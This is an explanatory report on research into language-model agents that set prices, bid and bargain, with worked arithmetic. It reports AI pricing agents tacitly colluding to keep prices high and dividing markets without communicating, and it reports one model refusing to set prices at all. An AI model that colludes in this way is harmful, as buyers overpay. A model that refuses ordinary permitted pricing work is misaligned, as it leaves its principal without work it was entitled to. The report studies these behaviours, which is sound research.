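# Tacit collusion and manipulation among language-model agents that price, bid and bargain

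## Agents that buy, sell and bid for others

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to take actions as well as write text. Firms and consumers have begun to let such agents decide what price to charge, how much to bid and which offer to accept. The person or firm an agent acts for is called its principal.

Concern about software that sets prices is older than language models. In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in simulations that simple programs, learning by trial and error, learned to charge high prices without exchanging messages. Those programs needed long and costly training before they priced well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) regard language models as more likely to bring the problem to real markets, because they don't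 need such training and they take instructions in plain language. Language models also bring a different risk. Because they read and write messages, the other party in a negotiation can try to talk them into a poor deal.

### Posting a price, bidding, bargaining

In a posted-price market, each seller names a price and buyers take it or leave it. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four language-model sellers into such a market for 200 rounds and published the full prompt. The prompt makes the agent the pricing manager of one firm, sets the goal as long-run cumulative profit, and states the number of firms, the unit cost (1.00) and the permitted price range (0 to 5). Each round, the agent receives two short notes it wrote the round before and a table of the last 20 rounds, which shows all four firms' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. It returns a price, plus a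 plan and an "insight" of at most 40 words each. The agent is never told the demand function, the rule that turns prices into sales, and it can communicate with the other sellers only through its prices. Lee adapted the prompt from Fish and colleagues, whose agents did not know that their competitor was a machine.

In an auction, the agent also submits a number, but a rule then determines who trades. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The agent has to know what the item is worth to its principal, and in a repeated auction it will usually have some record of earlier rounds. It tries to maximize the value of what it wins minus what it pays, so colluding buyers bid low. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10. Competition pushes their bids close to 10, but if both settle on 4, the winner gains 6 and the auctioneer receives about 6 less than under competition.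 When suppliers bid for a contract and the lowest offer wins, colluders bid high and the buyer overpays. Fish and colleagues found that language-model bidders in first-price auctions behaved much like the language-model sellers they studied.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which one buyer and one seller bargain through free-text messages. The agent under test sees the worst price it may accept, the permitted price range, and every offer and message from the other side. It is not told the other side's limit, how urgently that side wants a deal, or whether its stance is conciliatory or aggressive. On each turn, the agent returns a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price if it is making an offer, a message, and an estimate of the counterpart's hidden traits. Its goal is to gain as much as possible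 over having no deal. A seller's gain is the price minus its limit, and a buyer's is its limit minus the price. The counterpart's moves are set by formulas, and a language model only puts them into words, so that every agent faces the same opponent.

In other experiments, language models act as both buyer and seller. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) instruct the buyer to get the lowest price within a hidden budget and the seller to get the highest price above a hidden wholesale cost. The two agents negotiate in ordinary prose. One helper model extracts the current price from the seller's messages, and another classifies the buyer's replies as accept, reject or continue. This is closer to how people haggle than a fixed format is, but the recorded outcome can be wrong if a helper misreads a message.

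### Dividing the surplus

A buyer's reservation price is the most it would pay, and a seller's is the least it would accept. When the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal. The difference between the two reservation prices is the surplus, and a side's surplus share is the part of it that side obtains.

One episode from TERMS-Bench shows the arithmetic. The model Gemma 4 31B acted as seller with a reservation price of 43.6, and the simulated buyer's was 72.7, which left a gap of 29.1. Gemma opened at 75, more than the buyer could pay, and in the second round came down to 68.0 with a remark about showing that it was serious. The buyer accepted. The seller's share was

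(68.0 − 43.6) / (72.7 − 43.6) = 24.4 / 29.1 = 0.84

and the buyer kept the remaining 0.16, or 4.7 in money. An even split would have put the price at 58.15.

In TERMS-Bench, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent of the possible deals and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 per cent. But in the deals they closed, Doubao obtained 0.52 of the surplus on average and Claude 0.70. Counting deals alone would miss this difference. Outside the laboratory, a principal can seldom calculate its agent's share of the surplus, because the other side doesn't reveal its reservation price.

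### What counts as collusion

In explicit collusion, rivals fix prices, bids or market shares by exchanging messages or promises. In tacit collusion, they keep prices above the competitive level by responding to each other's behavior, without communicating or agreeing. The distinction matters legally because, as Lee notes, antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

Matching prices do not establish either kind of collusion. The four sellers in Lee's market have the same costs and face the same demand, so all four should charge the same price whether or not they collude. That price is about 1.33 if they compete (the Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone) and about 2.05 if they act as one monopolist. A rise in the wholesale price of fuel can make every filling station raise its prices at once, and two shops may post the same price simply because they bought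 the same software. Collusion can also occur without matching prices. Lee describes an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two language-model firms sold two products. Without exchanging messages, they divided the market, each withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

High prices are better evidence of collusion than uniform prices, but they are still ambiguous. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning algorithms producing outcomes above the competitive level without human design. This definition includes sellers that are bad at pricing as well as sellers that coordinate. When Lee filled a market with four copies of a small GPT model, prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled, and the firms captured none of the extra profit a monopolist would have made, so it is hard to call their behavior coordination.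 Some economists have raised a similar doubt about older trial-and-error programs, which may have kept prices high because they had tried too few low ones.

Rivals' reaction to a price cut distinguishes tacit collusion from error. If they cut their own prices and later raise them again, the expectation of retaliation is keeping the price high. An experimenter can test for this by rewinding a simulation, changing one seller's move and watching how the others respond. A regulator cannot do this in a real market, because it has only the prices that firms charged.

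### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulating an agent means influencing its choice with something irrelevant to whether the deal is good for its principal. Persuasion uses relevant facts. For example, a seller who truthfully writes that a used laptop has a new battery gives the buyer's agent a reason to pay more. If the agent pays more because the seller stuffed the listing with keywords or remarked on how pleasant the conversation had been, the seller has manipulated it.

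The same message can be relevant information or manipulation, depending on the facts behind it. "Another buyer is coming at five" is relevant if that buyer exists, but manipulative if the seller invented him. A "best seller" badge is informative if the platform awards it honestly and sales track quality, but not if sellers can buy it. A workable test is whether the principal would still consider the message a reason to take the deal if they knew exactly how it influenced the agent.

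This definition depends on the means used, so whether manipulation does damage is a separate question. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated sellers who learn to dress up their product descriptions with keywords, suggestive framing and anchors (initial figures that pull later judgements towards them), using a formula in place of the shopping agent. As long as the platform ranked products by quality, consumers were slightly better off, because the better sellers had larger margins and could afford more of the dressing-up. A lopsided split of the surplus also doesn't show that anyone was manipulated. Gemma's buyer accepted 68.0 under a rule that weighs the price offered, the time left, the buyer's own urgency and the pattern of the seller's concessions, but not the remark about being serious.

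### Who bears the loss

A firm has a strong incentive to replace an agent that gives away its margin to counterparts, provided it can see the loss, because the firm bears that loss itself. It has little private incentive to replace an agent that keeps prices high by avoiding price wars with competitors, since the firm gains while its buyers pay more. Pressure to fix that second problem has to come from customers or the authorities.

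Affonso uses the phrase "vertical tacit collusion" for a shopping platform and its sellers each learning, independently, to exploit the same weaknesses in consumers' agents. Despite its name, this is manipulation in this report's terms, because the platform and the sellers are not rivals and do not keep a price up by responding to each other. The consumer, who is the agent's principal, bears the loss.

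One trait could nevertheless contribute to both problems. An agent inclined to avoid conflict and repay goodwill may hesitate to undercut a rival or to hold out against a friendly counterpart. Some evidence supports each possibility. When Fish and colleagues rewound their simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the prices that followed were substantially higher. In TERMS-Bench, all 13 language models obtained less of the surplus when the counterpart's wording gave clues to its attitude than when it revealed little. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to agents conceding too much to warm language.

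Neither experiment put the same agent in both situations, though, and a comparison by provider suggests the opposite. In Lee's single-model markets, Claude came closest to monopoly profit, followed by Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT. The best-scoring models from the same four providers rank in the same order for surplus in TERMS-Bench, though the gaps at the lower end are narrow. If an agreeable temperament explained both results, the order should have been reversed. The comparison is rough, since Lee used cheap models with reasoning at its lowest setting and Zhang and colleagues used large ones at full effort. But it fits another explanation, that willingness to hold to a high price is profitable in both settings.

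### Where such agents already trade

Consumers mostly meet these agents as shopping assistants. According to Affonso, over 700 million weekly users have access to ChatGPT's shopping features, and Amazon reports that 250 million customers have used its assistant, Rufus. Agents that can pay are much newer. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents complete purchases, to some US subscribers of its Pro plan. The user still reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). Walmart announced in October that customers would be able to let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, but approval of every purchase remains the default, according to Medianews's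 *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*.

The sums agents spend are small so far. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will handle $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, and Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's agent, which has over 10 million users. The assistants that aren't blocked choose among listed offers and pay the listed price, so the people they buy for can lose from a biased choice but not yet from poor bargaining.

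Sellers have used repricing tools for longer. Lee cites research from 2016 that found them widespread on Amazon, though these were conventional algorithms. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing. Delta also bars shoppers' agents from making purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). It is unknown how language-model pricing tools behave towards one another in real markets because, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the deployments are too recent to have generated public data at scale.

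The evidence on procurement, the buying that firms do from suppliers, is thin and older. Aviso (2025), in *The Ultimate Guide to Agentic Commerce*, cites a PwC survey in which 79 per cent of senior executives said that their companies already used AI agents, and two-thirds reported productivity gains in work such as procurement. Those figures do not show whether any of the agents chooses suppliers or negotiates prices with them. Free-text bargaining between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent still happens mainly in laboratory experiments, though Luca and colleagues expect that it may soon become widespread. So far, the markets in which language models set every price or place every bid are ones that researchers built.

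## How prices stay high without an agreement

A seller charging the monopoly price can earn more in the current round by undercutting its rivals. If sellers cared only about that round, they would keep cutting until they all reached the Nash price, where a further cut would not raise profit. When sellers compete over many rounds, a rival that loses customers in one round can cut its own price in the next, so undercutting pays only if the immediate gain exceeds the later loss.

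### Logit demand and the collusion index

The gain from a price cut depends on how customers respond to it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, modelled that response with a standard formula called logit demand, and Lee took it over for the market with four language-model sellers. Each customer buys one of the products or buys nothing. The share who buy from seller i is

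q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / [e^((a − p_1)/μ) + … + e^((a − p_n)/μ) + e^(a_0/μ)]

where p_i is the seller's price, n is the number of sellers, a is the quality of the products (2 in Lee's market) and a_0 is the appeal of buying nothing (0). The parameter μ (0.25) measures how different the products are in customers' eyes. When μ is close to zero, the slightest price cut draws almost everyone. When it is large, most customers stay with the product they prefer. A seller's profit per round is its margin times its share, (p_i − c) × q_i, with a unit cost c of 1.

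The collusion index places the sellers' average profit π on a scale between the Nash profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

It equals 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers do as well as a monopolist. The table below shows what happens in Lee's market if all four sellers charge the same price. Lee reports the Nash and monopoly rows, and the other rows are calculated from the same formula.

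| Price charged by all four | Customers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (Nash) | 2% | 0.0815 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 5% | 0.143 | 0.51 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 24% | 0.2011 | 1 |
| 2.50 | 65% | 0.132 | 0.42 |
| 3.00 | 93% | 0.034 | −0.40 |

Sellers collect half of the extra profit at a price of 1.60, which is little more than a third of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Above the monopoly price, the index falls and eventually turns negative because so many customers leave the market. The index can therefore be low either when prices are competitive or when they are far above the monopoly price. Lee reports a second index, based on prices, to distinguish the two cases.

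### When holding the price pays

Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and each earns 0.2011 a round. Lee notes that a seller who cuts to 1.50 while the others keep their price raises its profit to 0.34 and lowers each rival's to 0.08. Cutting only to about 1.60 earns the seller more, 0.355, because the larger margin outweighs the smaller number of customers. Its gain in that round is about 0.154.

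In the simplest version of the theory, the rivals then drop to the Nash price for good, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. The undercutter now earns 0.0815 a round instead of 0.2011, a loss of about 0.12. The threat is believable because no seller can gain by being the first to leave the Nash price.

To compare a gain now with losses later, economists use a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A patient seller has a δ close to 1. Impatience lowers it, and so does any chance that the market will end before the next round. Holding the price pays if

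0.2011 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.355 + δ × 0.0815 / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning the monopoly profit forever, and the right side is the value of one good round followed by Nash profits forever. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

Both the 0.355 and the 0.56 are arithmetic from Lee's parameters, not results that Lee reports.

A firm that changes its prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so its δ is well above 0.56. Slow detection is a more realistic obstacle to keeping prices high. If rivals need ten rounds to notice a price cut and react, the undercutter earns extra profit for ten rounds, and the required δ rises to about 0.94. This is why even simple pricing software worries competition economists. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that software can detect and answer a price cut so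 quickly that undercutting hardly pays.

The threshold rises with the number of sellers, because undercutting is more tempting when there are more rivals to take customers from. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 0.40 for two sellers with otherwise identical parameters. A lower price is easier to sustain. If the four sellers hold 1.60 instead of 2.05, the threshold drops to about 0.26 (arithmetic), and they still collect half of the extra profit. Punishment can also be brief: for sellers with a δ of 0.95, two rounds at the Nash price are enough to wipe out the gain from undercutting the monopoly price.

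A high price can last when this condition holds, but sellers may not reach one. Charging the Nash price forever is just as stable, and so are many prices in between. Sellers who cannot talk have to settle on the same high price and learn how the others react to a cut only by watching prices. The argument also requires a game with no known last round. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody could punish a cut made in it, so all would undercut. Sellers would then have no future high price to protect in the round before, and would undercut in that round too. Lee's prompt therefore describes the game as lasting an unknown number of rounds.

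### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs could find such a strategy by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. In their main experiment, two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. Each program's table therefore had 225 rows, one for every pair of remembered prices, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program revised the cell it had just used:

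new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95, well above the two-seller threshold. Early on, the programs picked prices at random to explore. Over time, they increasingly picked the price with the highest value in the current row. They had no information about demand beyond their own profits and could not send messages. A session ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

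The collusion index averaged 0.85 across 1,000 sessions. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of exploration. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Tacit collusion seems to be harder for human subjects. A survey that Calvano and colleagues cite found it common in laboratory markets with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four, though in some newer experiments groups of three or four people have managed it.

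Unequal costs weakened the programs' collusion only moderately. When one seller's unit cost was a quarter of the other's, the index was 0.71. Collusion weakened more when one firm kept entering and leaving the market at random. The index then fell below 0.60, and undercutting became profitable in a sizable share of cases.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning, forced one to undercut the other for a single round, then let both act on what they had learned. At the most common shared price, 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. The undercutter also priced low in the same round as this response, before it had seen its rival's cut, as if anticipating it. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds.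 The episode cost the undercutter 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit, and across all the pairs, undercutting was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time.

This punishment is milder than a grim trigger, since no pair learned to punish forever and prices stayed well above the Nash level even at their lowest. Calvano and colleagues suggest that exploration rules out permanent punishment, because a program that experiments will eventually undercut by accident, and both sellers would then be stuck at low prices. After small forced price cuts, both programs priced even lower in the next round before recovering, which fits retaliation better than a drift back to a resting point.

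### Collusion or bad learning?

Trial-and-error programs can also charge high prices because they have learned badly. Suppose a program tries a low price only a few times, early on, while its rival is still choosing at random. If those rounds happen to earn little profit, the program gives the low price a bad score and may never try it again. Its price then stays high because it hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable, not because it has learned to expect retaliation.

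Several economists argue that some of the apparent collusion in simulations comes from how the programs learn. In Lee's account, Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) show that too little exploration can produce outcomes that look collusive, and Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) get similar outcomes from the structure of the learning rule itself. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that outcomes depend heavily on whether a program learns from counterfactual payoffs, meaning the profits it would have earned at other prices. A standard Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it charged. A program that also works out what a lower price would have earned can find a profitable cut without trying it.

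Calvano and colleagues were aware of the problem before most of these papers appeared. They cite a 2008 experiment in which Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learning firms choose how much to produce. The firms held back output, which raises prices, and they held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such firms cannot be colluding, because they cannot remember what a rival did or take later consequences into account.

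When Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory, the index fell to little more than the coarse price grid alone could produce, which is at most about 0.12. When they kept the memory but lowered δ to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. If prices had been high only because the programs learned badly, they should have stayed high after both changes. More exploration did not lower prices either. With three sellers, exploring for longer and learning more slowly raised the index from 0.64 to about 0.75. Across learning settings, harsher punishment correlated with higher profits, with a coefficient of 0.76.

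However, the index rose slightly again as δ fell below 0.35, which the theory of repeated games cannot explain. Calvano and colleagues think that a low δ makes the programs overwrite old experience too quickly, so some bad learning does occur in their market, though its effect on profit is small.

The checks are strong evidence that these particular programs were colluding in the strict sense. They do not cover every kind of learning program, and if Asker and colleagues are right, a firm's choice of software could decide whether its market is competitive. Customers pay too much whether high prices come from collusion or from a mistake by the programs, but the two problems call for different remedies. A high price that rests on a mistake lasts until a firm enters with a better program and undercuts it, but that firm would gain little by undercutting a program that retaliates. Calvano and colleagues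 found that an opponent, however clever, could gain almost nothing by exploiting their fully trained programs. Fish and colleagues, who also draw on later work, nevertheless count easy exploitation by competitors among the reasons firms might avoid such programs.

Another reason is how long the programs take to learn. At the middle of the range of learning settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years with a new price every five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but Calvano and colleagues found that most of the coordination was specific to the two programs that had trained together. When they matched trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Language-model sellers reach high prices much sooner, within a few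 dozen rounds according to Lee.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Since August 2013, they have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to websites, apps and navigation systems. The policy was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets a station's software track rivals' prices continuously. According to trade publications, pricing software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to stations in 2017.

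No public record shows which stations bought the pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from the stations' prices. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, describe the method in their summary of the version accepted for publication. The team looked for abrupt changes in how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. Because a single change could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met that test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving on the market.

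A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead. For example, a station with an ambitious new manager might buy the software but raise its margin for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidize new software for all its stations, a decision that should have little to do with any one station's circumstances. This method works only if brands that pushed the software did not also change their pricing in other ways at the same time.

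On this estimate, adoption raised a station's margin (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by about 15 per cent on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30 per cent for the same group of markets in its announcement of a talk by Ershov, so the precise size of the increase is less certain than where it occurred.

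Stations with no competitors did not gain from the software, and neither did lone adopters whose rival still set prices by hand. Both groups should have gained if the software merely predicted demand better or followed wholesale costs more closely, so the pattern counts against the most obvious innocent explanation.

Where all stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft that used three habits and classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, found that in markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted. Assad, Clark and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs were learning that undercutting is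 unprofitable.

That reading is plausible, but the programs cannot have learned the way Calvano's did. Even a station that changed its price every hour would make fewer than 9,000 changes in a year, about a hundredth of what the Q-learning sellers needed. Clark and Ershov note that commercial programs start by training on historical data, which would shorten the process. A simpler rule could also produce much of the observed behavior. If each station instantly matches any cut, an undercutter wins almost no customers, and neither station has to learn to punish a cut by going below the rival's price.

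Some economists would not call that collusion. Assad and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that Brown and MacKay have built a model in which prices rise without collusion because firms compete by choosing pricing algorithms instead of individual prices. In that model, according to Lee, prices rise for all sellers even when only one has the faster technology. The German data show no such rise where a single station adopted a pricing algorithm, so the model does not obviously fit this market, but it does show another way that quick reactions can soften competition.

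The researchers also could not see which vendor supplied each station. If two neighboring stations used separate programs, those programs must have reached the high price by responding to each other's prices. If the stations used the same program, it may have drawn on data from both, and the vendor would then have been coordinating its own customers' prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software in retail petrol to find out which of these happened.

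## What language-model sellers charge in pricing experiments

Fish and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for their Q-learning programs, and stopped each run after 300 rounds. In that market, the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. By the end of the runs, GPT-4 charged more than the Nash price on average, although its instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

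The researchers chose GPT-4 after testing each of five models as the only seller in a market, because they would learn little about competition from a model that cannot price well alone. GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended within six rounds because the model refused to set prices, in one case saying this might take advantage of consumers.

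### One round, step by step

Each round begins with a new prompt, much like the one Lee adapted from it. This prompt, however, includes results from the last 100 rounds instead of 20 and gives a price ceiling above which no customer would buy. The agent writes its observations, then its new plans and insights, and then a price. The notes matter because a language model retains nothing between calls. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 single-seller runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them between rounds.

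The prompt for round 10 of one two-seller run shows what an agent has to work with. The unit cost was $1 and the ceiling $4.51. The price history included these rounds:

| Round | Agent's price | Rival's price | Units sold | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.53 | 24.76 |
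| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.23 | 33.35 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 |

The rival's first price was far too high, but it then came down, and by round 9 both sellers charged 1.80. Each then earned 32.66, close to the 33.75 available at the monopoly price and well above the 22.29 at the Nash price. The agent had written in its notes that the best prices were 0.25 to 0.50 below the rival's, and that it would stay in that range while it gathered data. But its last two prices had equalled the rival's, so an agent's notes are only a rough guide to what it does.

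If the rival kept its price at 1.80 in round 10, the agent could raise its profit to 36.4 by cutting its own price to about 1.61 (calculated from the demand formula, which the agent does not see). Whether the cut is worth making depends on how the rival prices from round 11 on.

### How the wording of the prompt changes prices

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, P1 and P2. Both make long-run profit the top priority and include an instruction to explore different strategies. P1 adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". A merchant could write either version without thinking about collusion.

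The experiment ran 21 times for each version, with both sellers using the same one. Over the last 50 rounds, P2 sellers charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 a round, which works out to a collusion index of 0.55. P1 sellers charged substantially more, in some runs more than the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. Prices also stayed high when demand was subject to random shocks and when the two products differed in quality.

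The extra clause in P2 gave GPT-4 no new information. Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor usually increases sales, and the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. The clause seems to have worked by drawing attention to undercutting.

A third version kept P2's advice but replaced the long-run goal with an instruction to prefer early profit to later profit. Prices averaged 1.685 over 12 runs, almost exactly the P2 figure, although in theory impatience makes undercutting more attractive and should have lowered them. The agents also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, leads the model to give the future more weight.

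### Price wars in the notes and in the prices

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for the reason behind the P1 prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were about avoiding one, and 60 per cent of the 221 came from P1 sellers.

What an agent writes in its plan does not necessarily affect the price it sets next. Fish and colleagues tested this with the rewinding experiment described earlier, in which they replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erased its insights. Across 3,024 trials in early rounds, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot fully explain these changes, because the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

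The experiment shows that the written reasoning affects the price, but the effect is small. A rise of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price, though it comes from one sentence in one round and could build up if the agent kept repeating the thought. P1 sellers reacted less (0.020) than P2 sellers (0.058). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that P1 already inclines the model to avoid price wars, even when its notes don't mention them. The difference may also arise because P1 prices had less room to rise.

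Fish and colleagues then measured how sellers responded to each other between rounds 101 and 300. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a P1 seller's next price was about 0.01 lower on average, and roughly half of that drop carried over to the following round. P2 sellers responded about a fifth as strongly. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with reward and punishment, and note that the response was stronger under P1, the prompt with the higher prices.

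Punishment of that size, however, would still leave undercutting profitable. In the example above, a cut from 1.80 to 1.61 for one round gains the undercutter 3.7. If the rival then responds as the average P1 seller did, the undercutter loses only about 2 in total over all later rounds (arithmetic). A large, sudden cut may provoke a stronger response than the everyday price movements behind this average. Calvano and colleagues forced such a cut with their programs, but Fish and colleagues did not.

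One experiment suggests that retaliation can be very slow. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested an agent of the Fish design in a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. Its rival was a conventional learning algorithm called coin betting, which kept its price slightly below the agent's and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 rounds. The agent kept its price high for about 200 rounds before lowering it. A seller that relied on punishment to protect its high price would have cut its price much sooner.

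### What newer models repeat

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran P1 with GPT-5.2 set to a high level of reasoning. Prices still ended well above the Nash price, but profit averaged 27.2, which works out to a collusion index of 0.43. GPT-4 had come close to the monopoly level with the same prompt. If both sellers had always charged the average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between sellers. In a follow-up paper, Fish and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models also charged high prices, to varying degrees.

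In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the original experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again produced higher prices than P2, but prices under both were lower than in the original. Of the 21 P1 runs, 76 per cent ended above the Nash price, compared with 29 per cent of the P2 runs. The average P2 price was below the Nash price.

| Model and prompt | Average price, last 50 rounds | Position between Nash price (0) and monopoly price (1) |
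|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, P1 | well above 1.69; in some runs above 1.92 | in some runs above 1 |
| GPT-4, P2 | 1.69 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2, P1 | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 1.40 | −0.17 |

The DeepSeek rows use the seven runs per prompt with a unit cost of 1, and the positions for the GPT models are calculated from Fish and colleagues' averages. The last column is based on prices, so it can differ from the collusion index.

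Garra also repeated two of the three analyses of motive. DeepSeek's plans mentioned price wars in 1,610 sentences, far more often than GPT-4's, and P1 sellers wrote 74 per cent of the sentences about avoiding one. The link between punishment and high prices did not replicate. DeepSeek's P2 sellers responded about twice as strongly to a rival's last price as its P1 sellers did, yet charged less. Sellers who follow each other's prices closely can evidently settle at a low price as well as a high one.

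Bichler and colleagues found a different way to get competitive prices. They started from the Fish design and changed one feature at a time. It made little difference whether the model could set any price, chose from a list of 21 prices or returned probabilities over that list. Prices fell most when they hid the rival's price or replaced the round-by-round table with a summary. Making both changes together lowered prices considerably further. Results varied widely among the five runs of each variant, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the size of their effects.

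The contrast was starker in the market where the cheaper seller gets all the sales. Agents of the Fish design kept prices high, while agents that saw summaries and set their pricing for 25 or 50 rounds at a time soon dropped to the lowest prices on the list. Calling the model less often also costs less, so a seller of cheap goods might choose the more competitive arrangement to save money.

These repeats support a narrower claim than the original headline. Several models charge prices above the competitive level when they are given their rivals' price history and a prompt that stresses profit. With other wording or less information, they may price at or near that level.

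### Dividing the market between two products

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms choose how much to produce of two goods. Each good's price was 100 minus half the two firms' total output of it. In the main version, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were the reverse. The agents played 50 rounds, without knowing that number, and in each round saw results from the previous 15.

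Each firm earns about 1,444 a round if both compete in both goods, and 1,800 if each makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, at the monopoly quantity. A firm that then re-entered the other's market for one round would gain 200, but if this restored full competition, it would earn 356 less in every later round (all figures calculated from the published parameters). Any reasonably patient firm would therefore do better to keep the division.

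In the run that Lin and colleagues present in detail, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the goods completely between them. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, was 27 per cent lower than under competition. Once a firm left a market, it never returned. Agents also divided the markets when their costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50, so efficient specialization cannot be the main reason. Lin and colleagues tested six models, and many divided the markets, but only a few held back enough output to hurt consumers.

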